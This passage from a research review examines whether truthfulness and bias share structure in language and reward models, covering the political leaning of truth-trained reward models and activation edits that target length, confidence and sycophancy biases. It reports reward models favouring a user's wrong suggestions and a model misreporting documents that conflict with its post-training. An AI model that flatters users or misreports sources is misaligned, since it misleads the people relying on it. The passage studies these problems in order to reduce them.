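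Left-leaning statements could also score higher because they agree more often with established facts, but the results by topic give this explanation only limited support. Climate change, a topic that relies heavily on scientific evidence, did not stand out in the models trained on truth. The left-leaning advantage was largest for labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty. Many positions on these three subjects depend on values as well as facts.

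Pretraining may matter more. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.66 to 6.29 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the datasets it examined. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the data at 0.88, though with so few issues the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.98. If a model learns to associate left-leaning text with reliable sources, training that rewards truth could strengthen that association without any political examples.

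*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that alignment inevitably produces a left-leaning bias. Training on human preferences cannot explain the result here, because these reward models started from base models and had no such training. That training could have contributed to the left-leaning bias that Fulay and colleagues also found in three existing reward models.

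The experiment lacks a comparison with a different training goal. Reward models trained to score grammatical sentences higher, or trained on the same truth datasets with shuffled labels, would show whether the leaning comes from learning about truth or from training a Pythia model to score text at all. Another weakness is that a language model wrote the statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive.

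### Removing biases from reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) edited activations in reward models. The biases they studied concern the form of an answer, such as its length or expressed confidence, not social groups. They took the difference between mean activations at the last token of the final layer and projected it out before the model computed its score.

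Removing the bias direction worked well for some biases. In an older reward model that favoured long answers, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a benchmark the researchers had not used to build the direction. All five models also preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant ones, which could teach a language model to sound sure when it is wrong. Removing the direction for hesitation reduced this preference. The models still favoured direct answers on questions they could judge correctly, and average accuracy on the general benchmark stayed within a point of its original 70.1%.

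Removing directions could also destroy useful information. When the researchers removed directions for stated confidence (low, medium or high), the correlation between a model's preferred confidence level and its correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A half-strength edit left the second model's correlation unchanged.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that each reward model judged correctly without a hint, then added a user's suggestion. The table shows how often the model favoured the suggested answer, in per cent.

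| Reward model | Wrong suggestion (ideal: 0) | Right suggestion (ideal: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

Removing the agreement direction could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. A simple bonus for agreeing would be easy to remove. Suppose the right answer scores 2, the wrong one 1, and agreement with the user adds 1.5. A wrong suggestion then wins by 2.5 to 2. Without the bonus, the right answer wins by 2 to 1, whatever the user suggests. The actual edit did worse, so the agreement direction probably overlaps with signals that the model uses to judge answers.

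*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a similar conflict in language models, in which suppressing sycophancy can also make a model less likely to change its answer for good reasons. The paper's method for separating sycophancy from rational updating, which makes their steering directions orthogonal, is preliminary and was tested only on TruthfulQA.

Reducing a bias in the reward model can also make a language model more truthful. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) edited reward-model neurons linked to formatting preferences, then used the reward models to label training data. Language models trained on this data were more truthful on TruthfulQA in three of four settings. Truthfulness and bias can therefore be connected through the training signal, even if the language model represents them separately.

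### Shared structure or crude interventions?

Crude interventions explain the side effects of steering better than a general link between truthfulness and bias does. The direction of these effects varies between models and methods, and most of the measured change is for the worse. It is still plausible that truthfulness and bias overlap somewhat in narrower settings.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) provides the best evidence for shared structure. It studied how Gemma-3-27B misreports documents that conflict with what its post-training favours. The researchers compared activations for conflicting and agreeing versions of 82 documents, of which 55 concerned social bias, 14 health and safety, and 13 science. A single direction explained 76% of the variation in the differences, and 98% of the documents fell on the same side of it. Steering along a corresponding direction raised the share of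 faithful answers from 76% to 93%. But the researchers built the steering direction from all the topics together. The case for shared structure would be much stronger if a direction built only from the social bias documents also made the model report scientific documents faithfully.

Tests of outputs suggest a similarly narrow connection. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) varied the bias in seven models and found a significant effect on hallucinations in 85 of 105 comparisons. The effect appeared for hallucinations involving unfairness but not for common hallucinations. A stereotype can lead a model to make a false claim about a person without affecting its accuracy on other subjects.

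To rule out general damage, researchers need random controls for side effects as well as for the intended effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) provides a suitable design, comparing steering vectors with random vectors of equal length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupt unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors do. The steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124 on the intended behaviour, while the controls' effects were near zero. If a truthfulness vector changed bias much more than these controls did, and in the same direction across several models, general damage would no longer be a good explanation.

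Tests of whether two behaviours share components also need a comparison with chance. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) makes this point about an earlier claim that hallucination and sycophancy share neurons for "over-compliance". The earlier work showed that a classifier transferred between datasets, but did not measure how many neurons the two behaviours had in common.

A more direct experiment would project a bias direction out of a truthfulness vector and steer with the remainder, at a level of disruption matched to the original vector's. If truthfulness still improved but bias no longer changed, the side effect would have come from an avoidable overlap between the vector and the bias direction. If both effects disappeared, the two behaviours would probably depend on the same component. If bias changed as much as before, the cause would be either general disruption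 or a bias signal that the chosen direction had missed.
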